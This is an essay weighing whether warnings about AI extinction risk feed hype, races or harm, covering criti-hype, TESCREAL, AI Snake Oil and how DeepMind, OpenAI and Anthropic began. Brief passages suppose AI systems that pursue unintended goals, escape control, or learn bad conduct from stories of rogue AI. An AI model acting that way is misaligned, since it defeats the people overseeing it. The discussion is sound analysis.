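# Does talk of AI risk help create what it warns about? Criti-hype, race narratives and TESCREAL

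## What the critics claim, and how talk can change its subject

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could kill everyone. They speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critics answer that such warnings also advertise the technology, draw money and talent to it, and push companies and governments to build it faster. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named part of this charge "criti-hype". Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the talk of extinction to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attack the claims about what AI can do.

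The argument intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that Coxon wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable".

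Coxon anticipated the obvious reply and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". Richard Seymour disagreed in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He used the word criti-hype, though he granted that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He argued that a machine that could end humanity is also a machine that deserves a huge share of society's resources, and that the danger becomes a reason to build it, because conscientious people must do so before unscrupulous people do. Seymour also disputed the danger itself, arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers ascribe goals to it because doing so predicts its behaviour, then start treating those goals as real causes that could produce further ones, such as self-preservation. This argument is not decisive, since a system that reliably acts as if it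 had goals can do damage whether or not they are real, and the argument has no bearing on who profits from the warning.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, left open whether the warnings are true. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that a risk can be real and talking about it can still sell the product, whether or not the speaker intends it. He noted that an open letter of March 2023 had called for a pause in AI development in much the same terms as Coxon, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. This doesn't show that the warnings attracted the investment, since the products also improved over the same period. Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials fits a little awkwardly with his thesis, because he found themes of empowerment and efficiency in them. Paid advertising,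 then, seems to promote help with letters and book clubs, though investors may respond to a different pitch than customers do.

This exchange mixes three questions: whether a warning is true, whether it serves someone's interest, and whether it changes the thing it describes. A warning that is good for business can still be honest and accurate, and any warning, self-serving or not, may have no effect on what it describes.

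### Vinsel's essay

In "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype" (February 2021), Vinsel defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". When a promoter claims that a technology will transform society for the better, this kind of critic accepts that it will transform society but says the change will be for the worse. Vinsel compared the result to a start-up's press release with a hellscape laid over it. Neither the promoter nor the critic checks whether the technology works as advertised. Vinsel called the resulting fears "wishful worries", a phrase he borrowed from the historian David C. Brock, meaning problems it would be nice to have compared with what people actually suffer now.

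Vinsel's examples came mostly from outside the industry. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, and Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* both warn that online platforms can steer what people do. Vinsel objected that such critics largely accepted the platforms' own claims about their power. He also faulted the AI Now Institute, a research group generally hostile to the big technology companies, for relying on a forecast by McKinsey, a consultancy that is paid to advise firms on the changes it predicts.

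He thought universities had a financial motive for the same habit, and cited research on the ethics of new sciences. The Human Genome Project set up a programme on its ethical, legal and social implications in 1990 and gave it 3 to 5 per cent of the budget, according to American Science's *STS and the Spectre of ELSI* (2012). Nanotechnology got a similar arrangement. Bioethics Today's *Nanoethics* reports a speaker's slide that put US federal spending on this kind of nanotechnology research at $42.6 million in one year, against $125 million for the genome institute's programme over its whole life to 2003. Scholars who depend on such grants have a reason to treat a technology as momentous before it exists. The American Science post had also described other distortions: researchers who need scientists' cooperation may soften their criticism, and hardly anyone studies the ailing electricity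 grid.

Vinsel argued that criti-hype lends promoters credibility, because even their opponents vouch for the product's power, and that it draws attention away from ordinary problems that technology causes or could ease. He said explicitly that technology carries risks. In a later essay, which Neil Selwyn summarises in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel told critical researchers to start with present suffering, such as bad housing or dirty water, and only then ask what part technology plays.

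His targets were academics and social critics who had, in his view, been taken in. Other writers used the word against the industry. In the same month, Cory Doctorow applied it in Pluralistic (2021) to AI scientists who warn of mass unemployment, because he thought they were overpromising while appearing to confess. Warnings of extinction became a target later. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied the term to the pause letter of March 2023, and Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) applied Brock's "wishful worries" to long-range fears about AI. By October 2026, Jones (2026) was defining criti-hype in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of technology.

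This shift changes what a critic has to prove. To make his case against Zuboff, Vinsel needed to show that she had repeated the companies' claims without checking them. Coxon and Hubinger worked inside a company that builds the systems, so a critic can't assume that they took their views from a press release. The critic has to show either that those views are wrong or that the company gains from them, and each claim needs its own evidence.

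### How the forecasts turned out

Critics who call a technology hype are making a forecast too. In 2021 Vinsel thought that enthusiasm for AI was already fading and that mass displacement of workers was not coming, and he held to this in 2022. In June 2022 Vinsel and Funk, in *Blinded by the Hype*, proposed judging technologies by what people pay for them. They put the AI market at $17 billion, against $446 billion for e-commerce in 2000, and expected the bubble to burst and leave little behind. *Web3, the Metaverse, and the Lack of Useful Innovation* (American Affairs, 2022), which they wrote with a third author, gave a higher figure of $58.3 billion for AI software and services in 2021 but reached much the same conclusion.

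The forecast about enthusiasm failed by the test that Vinsel and Funk chose. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported that November from the company's securities filing. The company also made an operating loss of $567 million, so Vinsel and Funk's complaint about unprofitable start-ups has held up better. AI systems also became more capable. METR, an organisation that tests them, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on some checkable tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The companies' boasts in 2021 came closer to predicting this than Vinsel did.

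The effect of AI on jobs has to be judged separately, because measuring what a system can do doesn't show what employers do with it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. That autumn, the Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole US labour market and found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT. Both results predate the strongest current models. Still, when Jones listed the promised job losses in October 2026 among the things that had not happened, the 2025 figures supported him on mass displacement, though not on young workers in some occupations. Vinsel's forecast has also held so far on mass displacement.

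In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, he advised business readers to focus on the present because analysts are so bad at forecasting the effects of technology. The same caution applies to sceptical forecasts. The concept of criti-hype remains valid despite his mistake about AI, but it doesn't help distinguish inflated claims from correct ones. Pluralistic offered a better remedy from the start, which was to find out what the technology can and cannot do.

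### Descriptions that change what they describe

Criti-hype concerns critics who repeat a false picture. The charge that warnings help create the danger relies on a different idea, performativity, which means that a description, theory or forecast can change the thing it describes. The word goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out in the 1950s that some utterances do things instead of reporting them. For example, someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise by saying it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton had described a related effect, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make depositors rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

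Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, classified such effects in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). People may use a theory with no great consequence, or their use of it may change the world. It can make the world more like the theory's description, a self-confirming effect he called "Barnesian" after the sociologist Barry Barnes, or less like it, a self-defeating effect he called "counterperformativity".

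MacKenzie's example of self-confirmation is the pricing of options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. At first, prices on the new Chicago options exchange did not fit the formula well. Black then sold traders sheets of calculated prices. Traders bought options priced below the sheet's figures and sold those priced above them, which pushed market prices towards the formula. Within several years the fit was close. MacKenzie credits part of the improvement to this use of the formula, along with other changes such as cheaper trading.

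Portfolio insurance drew on the same body of theory and shows the reverse. To limit their losses, funds that adopted it sold stock-index futures as the market fell, in amounts the theory prescribed. The calculation assumed that prices would move smoothly and that the funds' own sales would not disturb them. Many large funds were using the method by 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 22 per cent. The method required them to sell more when buyers were scarce, and prices moved in sudden jumps, contrary to the theory's assumption. MacKenzie considers it plausible but not proven that portfolio insurance contributed to the crash, since nobody can know how the day would have gone without it.

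In both cases somebody used the theory, the traders by carrying the sheets and the funds by placing the orders. Anyone who argues that warnings about AI are performative likewise needs to show who used the warnings and how. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, call doomsday scenarios "highly performative" and give examples from politics. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed a warning about extinction from the Center for AI Safety in a speech in September 2023. The same organisation helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it. In these cases warnings altered politics, but not in a direction that makes extinction more likely. If the bill's tests had worked, they would have made it less likely. People who raise an alarm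 generally hope it will be self-defeating, meaning that it will help prevent what it warns about.

### Four claims, and a conflict between them

"Talk of AI risk makes things worse" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

- Warnings attract money and founders. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype in general as a builder of collective belief that drives investment. To support the claim one would want founders or investors who acted because of the warnings, since good sales would explain much of the money anyway.
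- Warnings feed a race. A race narrative holds that rivals are competing to build advanced AI first, so that one's own side must not slow down. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* casts the US government, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as "chief enabler" of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. Profit and national rivalry could produce such a race without help, so the question is how much fear adds.
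- Warnings distract from harms that AI already causes. This is the distraction hypothesis, and Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, puts it in his title. It requires that concern about extinction displaces concern about, say, surveillance. The two might equally well rise together.
- Warnings shape how AI models behave. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which includes a great many stories and essays about AI that turns on people. According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, models behave worse because they have learned from such text. Researchers can test this directly, by changing the text and measuring the model.

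A warning could bring in money or cause distraction without making extinction any more likely. It would be self-confirming, in MacKenzie's sense, if it led to a race that made developers careless, or if a model picked up bad conduct from descriptions of such conduct. The two main forms of the charge, that a warning is criti-hype and that it is self-confirming, contradict each other when applied to the same danger. Calling a warning criti-hype implies that the danger is exaggerated, perhaps a fantasy, but a warning can help make a danger real only if that danger is possible.

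A critic can say in three ways, without contradiction, that the danger is unreal and that warnings help create it. The first is to say that the claims hold at different times, as in Merton's bank, where the rumour is false on Monday and true by Friday. But then the danger is real by Friday, and whoever repeats the warning that day is right. The second is to say that warnings have raised the risk from half a per cent to one per cent, while alarmists put it at ten. That is consistent, but it concedes a one per cent chance of extinction, and most people would not call concern about that hype. The third is to say that the claims are about different dangers. Seymour, writing in Jacobin, treats superintelligence as a fantasy and also says that fear of it drives companies to build AI. Both can be true if the companies end up building something other than what Coxon fears.

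## Arguments from ideas and texts: TESCREAL and AI Snake Oil

Gebru and Torres make the charge much as Seymour does. They give little credit to stories of a machine that saves or kills everyone, but argue that trying to build one already does harm. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias. Torres is a philosopher who writes about the history of ideas about human extinction, and belonged for years to one of the movements Torres now attacks. In April 2024 the two published "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence" in the journal First Monday, asking which ideologies drive the race to AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, says they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and connections, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

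### Seven ideologies, one bundle

The letters of the acronym follow roughly the order in which the movements appeared. Torres had explained them in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

- Transhumanism is the project of re-engineering people into "posthumans" who might live for ever or think far better than anyone does now.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, active from the late 1980s.
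- Singularitarianism looks forward to the Singularity, a moment when technology outruns human understanding, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself.
- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, adds the merging of people with machines and the re-engineering of space and time.
- Rationalism is a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and tries to improve how people reason.
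- Effective altruism tries to work out, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then.

Gebru and Torres treat these ideologies as one bundle because they share ancestors, members and a story about the end of history, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. Gebru and Torres also find the same discriminatory attitudes, preoccupation with IQ and very rich supporters throughout. Torres's favourite example, in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, knows Goertzel well and helped to found longtermism. His institute also shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

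It is less clear who else belongs. In the 2023 article, Torres first limits "TESCREAList" to someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, then extends it to anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies. Under the looser definition, an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and worries about the far future is a TESCREAList, regardless of her views on posthumans.

Gebru and Torres trace TESCREAL to eugenics through transhumanism. Anglo-American eugenicists of the early twentieth century, following Francis Galton, wanted to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Later advances in genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people directly within one generation. Gebru and Torres call the movement that took up this idea a second wave of eugenics. Some people belonged to both movements, including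 Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes survived too. Bostrom once listed as an existential risk the possibility that intellectually gifted people would have too few children, leaving a species "less brainy but more fertile". In the 1990s he had claimed on the Extropians' mailing list that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and called the email disgusting, but Torres objects that he apologised for a slur in it without withdrawing the claim.

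Gebru and Torres argue that this outlook drives the race to AGI, though they grant that not everyone who works on AGI shares it. They say believers see a superintelligent machine as the shortest way to the posthuman future and so feel obliged to build one. In 2023, Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google also want profit. In *TESCREAL*, a later entry for a reference work, Torres goes further and calls the ideologies the "root causes" of the race.

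According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute that Gebru founded, companies talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. A company that presents itself as protecting humanity from a future machine draws less scrutiny for what it does now. Torres gives the example of OpenAI in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* The company's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, but it hired a firm that paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sift through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Texts can show that companies use such language, but showing that it works would require a case in which a regulator, court or customer excused a company because of it.

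Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks. They argue that engineers can't design adequate safety tests for a machine meant to do anything. This argument doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics, and I think it is the most durable part of the paper.

Evaluators such as METR test general systems on a sample of many tasks, but success on those tasks isn't enough to certify a system for a use that nobody has tested.

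### Descent, motive and discredit

The paper combines the claims that the ideas have a particular origin, that they motivate the people who build AGI, and that their origin counts against them. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Texts and membership lists are good evidence of intellectual descent, and the case is solid for transhumanism and its close relatives. It is weaker for effective altruism, because little connects Huxley to a malaria charity. Torres writes in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the movement began around 2009 with an exclusive focus on global poverty, and that its leaders turned to the far future later.

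Motives are harder to establish from texts, because people who give lofty reasons for a project may believe them or may have added them afterwards. Even a sincere statement can fit several outlooks. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* cites the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" as a longtermist obligation. But he meant deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and someone with no interest in the far future could say the same.

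There are also rival explanations. The AI Now Institute describes AGI as a term that companies such as OpenAI revived in the 2010s and later made central to their marketing. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, gives much of the credit to science fiction, which has supplied engineers with ambitions for generations. Since more quotations won't decide between these accounts, it would help to have evidence of what founders and funders did, especially when their beliefs conflicted with profit.

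An old objection to the claim that an idea's eugenic origins discredit it is that this commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* jokes that if having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather made someone a eugenicist, all of that man's descendants would be eugenicists. Galton, a eugenicist, also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which nobody rejects on his account.

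Ancestry can still be a reason to look for inherited assumptions, provided the critic then finds them in what people say today. *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism* (2025) does this for disability, arguing that Bostrom and two other philosophers, John Harris and Julian Savulescu, who see a duty to prevent many disabled births, are closer to the old eugenics than they admit. This criticism does not depend on any of the three having heard of Huxley. But it concerns reproduction and has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape control. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts Gebru and Torres's genealogy as the history of AI safety and adds that the "humanity" to be saved leaves out Black and marginalised people. This is a serious complaint about whose present troubles get attention, but extinction would kill the people it says are left out as well as everyone else.

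### Brennan's objections

The most detailed reply is the writer Ozy Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. It deals mainly with Torres's own articles, which are more sweeping than the joint paper. Brennan grants that the concept has a use. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely and Andreessen wants it to go as fast as possible, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares this to the common ground a medieval peasant would notice between Republicans and Democrats.

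Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can fear advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to colonise space. The joint paper partly avoids this objection by conceding that some people in the race don't share the ideology, but the looser definition of a TESCREAList is open to it.

Brennan also disputes that the ideas are dangerous. Torres relies heavily on thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person is better than putting a speck in the eye of an unimaginable number of people. Brennan answers that philosophers routinely use repugnant cases to test moral principles, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on the ones he cites. Most people who work on AI risk expect powerful AI within decades and think the danger is substantial. They don't generally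 reason from tiny probabilities multiplied by vast future populations. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud, is the obvious counterexample to the view that the ideas are harmless. Brennan replies that the movement condemned him and that every large movement contains wrongdoers. This reply addresses the charge that the movement was complicit better than it addresses the worry that pursuing grand goals makes people less scrupulous.

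Brennan points out that anyone who makes sacrifices now to limit climate change already cares about future people. The disagreement, Brennan argues, is therefore about facts. People who think AI may cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is too strong, because the philosophy matters a good deal when the probability is low. In Brennan's own example, if climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, most people should give it somewhat more priority, while a longtermist should consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. The philosophy matters much less at the ten per cent that Hubinger gives for AI, because a ten per cent chance of death within a decade would alarm people who care only about themselves and their children.

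Last, Brennan criticises Torres's calls to slow or halt technological innovation and end economic growth, saying that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent today. The figures are evidence against Torres's programme but not against the analysis of Silicon Valley. Brennan's conclusion that the critique "comes from" a rejection of progress repeats the mistake of judging an argument by its source.

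### One hoped-for future, two camps

A further problem for the claim about motive is that Andreessen wants AGI built and Yudkowsky wants it stopped. If the same outlook leads to both positions, it can't by itself explain why anyone builds AGI.

Torres answers that the camps have "more or less identical" visions of the future they want, and calls their quarrel a "family dispute". Torres places them an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet square, with researchers who study AI's present harms three feet away. Both camps want to spread through space and fill it with minds, mostly digital ones. They differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

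This explains why both camps think AGI is so important. It also implies that they act differently because they estimate the risk differently. Someone who shares the hope but thinks doom is likely will try to stop the work, so warnings that raise people's estimates of the risk should slow the race, unless the listener decides that only he can build AGI safely. That may have happened at some laboratories, but it is a separate claim from the one about utopia. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of what AI executives say, allows that longtermism can either prompt criticism of AGI or make pursuing it look necessary.

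Other scholars who share some of Gebru and Torres's doubts are wary of treating the TESCREAL ideologies as a single bundle. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) names Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk overstating how uniform their target is. Grba writes that neither effective altruism nor the study of existential risk is monolithic, though he thinks techno-utopian ideas dominate both. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) finds weaknesses in longtermism and effective altruism as guides to AI's social and political effects, but still takes long-term risks seriously.

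*The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) fits the TESCREAL bundle even less neatly. Ćirković defends both transhumanism and the study of existential risk, arguing that no future is possible unless humanity survives, yet he dismisses the idea that AI will exterminate us as "unsupported nonsense". Torres could reply that Ćirković wants the posthuman future and simply thinks it is safe. That would be true, but it would make the bundle compatible with almost any view about AI.

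Tracing where the warnings came from can't show whether they are true, and Torres argues that question separately. Torres distinguishes extinction in the plain sense, which everyone has reason to fear, from the loss of a cosmic posthuman future, which Torres thinks nobody need mourn. Torres doubts that AI will cause extinction, arguing that nobody has described a believable way it could. Bostrom imagined hidden nanofactories that release nerve gas, and Yudkowsky imagined airborne artificial bacteria that kill everyone at the same moment. To Torres, the reply that a superior mind would find means we can't imagine is an appeal to magic. Safety researchers commonly answer that one can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. The comparison shows that a forecast can be reasonable without a detailed mechanism, but a contest between humanity and a machine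 lacks the fixed rules and long record of results that chess has.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on hype and extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024) at Princeton University, make an argument that doesn't depend on what AI developers secretly hope for. They use "snake oil" to mean AI that does not and cannot work as its sellers claim. They find most of it in software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. They are much more impressed by generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

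In *AI Snake Oil*, Kapoor and Narayanan blame companies, academic researchers and journalists for the hype. Companies sell products without letting outsiders check them. The American firm Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of the cases in their test. Academic researchers produce hype partly out of ambition and partly by accident. A common error is to let information about the answers leak into the data a model learns from, which makes the model look far more accurate than it is. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan reported that reviewers had found such errors in 17 fields. Journalists, short of time and dependent on companies for access, often pass on press releases with little checking.

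Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction start from Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. They object that the story requires a machine that can outwit humanity but can't tell that its owners didn't want this. A machine that took instructions so literally, they argue, would fail at much easier tasks long before anyone gave it power. Safety researchers reply that a system might understand what people want and still pursue something else, because training rewarded behavior that only looked right. I find this a convincing answer to their objection, though it leaves open how often training goes wrong in this way and whether developers would notice.

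In a July 2024 essay, they added that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. This objection applies to Hubinger's ten per cent and equally to anyone who is sure that the figure is close to zero.

### When restriction adds to the danger

"AI as Normal Technology", which Narayanan and Kapoor published with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their alternative. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from using those products, and they expect use to lag because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, since owners first had to redesign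 the buildings and the jobs. The delay gives people time to correct mistakes. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system gets power only if people give it power.

From this, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fear can make things worse. People who expect a catastrophe from dangerous AI in the wrong hands will want to confine it to a few trusted companies or governments, for example by licensing developers or restricting models that anyone can download. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, so the restrictions must grow more intrusive to keep working. They also give a handful of providers more power, expose all users of a popular model to the same flaw at once, and reduce access for outsiders who might have found the flaw or built defences. When a dangerous system does get out, society is less ready for it. Narayanan and Kapoor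 prefer resilience, which means strengthening the systems that attacks would target, such as computer networks and public health.

Unlike the charge of criti-hype, this argument is consistent with believing that the danger is real. The effect would be self-confirming in MacKenzie's sense, but only if a government adopted the restrictions. The argument rests mostly on analogy, above all with computer security, where wide access helps defenders find and repair faults. How far the analogy holds depends on the threat. A company can repair software in days, but nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen that quickly. A restriction that lasts only a few months might also give defenders a head start without entrenching anyone.

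Forecasters who expect much faster change have responded to the essay. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in July 2025, objected that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, as doctors and lawyers do when they consult a chatbot on their own. His colleagues, who had published the scenario "AI 2027", also expect AI to speed up AI research, and a laboratory can use its own models without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that last point, it is hard to cite them as people who think there is nothing to worry about.

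Their premise about adoption has held up in part. Anthropic's revenue shows that customers now take up AI very quickly, but the US labour market showed no clear disruption overall in 2025. The essay had predicted this gap between buying a technology and reorganising work around it. On capability, Narayanan and Kapoor have put more weight on reliability. Their paper with colleagues, "Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability" (February 2026), reported that large gains in AI agents' capability had brought only small gains in their consistency, though stronger models have appeared since.

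The premise most open to doubt is that slow adoption will always leave time to respond. METR found that models can sometimes complete long tasks, mostly in software, and software is much of what an AI laboratory produces. A laboratory that wants to use its own model to build the next one has far fewer people to persuade than a hospital, which may need years to change its routines around a new tool.

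## The historical record: laboratories, investment and the race

The best evidence that warnings helped start a race comes from how the laboratories began. Several founders and early investors explained their reasons in emails, interviews and testimony, and worry about AI appears in the histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How three laboratories began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, when few investors took that aim seriously. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (June 2024), Torres recounts how they found one who did. Hassabis and Legg spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had set up with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis then followed Thiel to his mansion and asked for money, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million.

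Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made his fortune from Skype, invested in later rounds and has said his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he doubted AI was dangerous until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in an airport restaurant.

Tallinn invested in DeepMind because he was afraid, but Thiel apparently had other reasons. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he thought the field too expensive and mainstream to put in more. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky started out wanting to bring the singularity closer. DeepMind's first money therefore came from a circle of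 people who took superintelligence seriously, whether they dreaded it or were enthusiastic about it.

In 2011 Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", but he also worried that warnings might make companies or governments panic in secret and set off an arms race. TIME reports that he raised the dangers with job applicants to see how they would react. NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reports that Google agreed to create a safety and ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million.

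The sale gave other people a new fear, that Google would develop AI first. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies. A month later Altman suggested holding back a planned letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way.

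Much of the founders' fear was that one person or company would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By 2017 his colleagues had the same fear about him. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", in an email quoted by readers of *OpenAI Email Archives*. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported that they also told him his proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Warnings of tyranny and of extinction both assume very powerful AI, but only a warning of tyranny gives each rival a reason to build it first.

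OpenAI's founders did not recruit by frightening people. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent, and the opening paragraphs they drafted promised to benefit humanity and keep AI out of "the hands of the few", without mentioning extinction. Musk also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. When DeepMind prepared counteroffers, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

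Musk gave a simpler account in court in April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quoted his testimony: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" Page, a Google co-founder, had allegedly used the word for someone who prefers humans to digital life. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, so it helped him to describe that mission as a response to Page's indifference. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jury rejected his claims without ruling on their merits, so the verdict doesn't settle which side's history was right. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) concluded that power struggles had soon consumed the founders. The emails from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence than the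 testimony because the people writing them were making plans rather than arguing a case. They support Musk on one point, that fear of Google's AI was among the reasons for OpenAI from the start.

Altman has credited Yudkowsky as well. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind to get funding and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Torres, who quotes the remark in Salon, acknowledges that Altman was partly teasing a man who wanted the work to stop. Altman's claim about DeepMind's funding fits the story of the summit, but the evidence for his claim about OpenAI is mainly his own word.

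Dario Amodei and six other former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the group left in part because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for the new company. He said his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". But he also saw at the time that another company would add to the competition ("this is proliferation"). By 2023 he had decided that his plan had failed.

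Tallinn has since argued that Amodei could easily have raised the same sum from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. Tallinn has an obvious interest in believing this, but other companies founded by people from OpenAI did raise money that way. If he is right, his fear of AI affected who owned Anthropic's shares more than whether the company existed. The founders' fear is harder to dismiss as a cause, since without it they might have stayed at OpenAI.

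### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Altman's email of May 2015 contains most of an argument that many founders have used since. They argue that AI is coming whatever they do, that it matters a great deal who builds it first, and that they should build it because they would be more careful than the others.

The warning about danger is only the middle step in the argument for building AI. Fear becomes a reason to build when people also believe that nobody can stop AI, and each new laboratory makes that belief look more reasonable to the founders of the next one.

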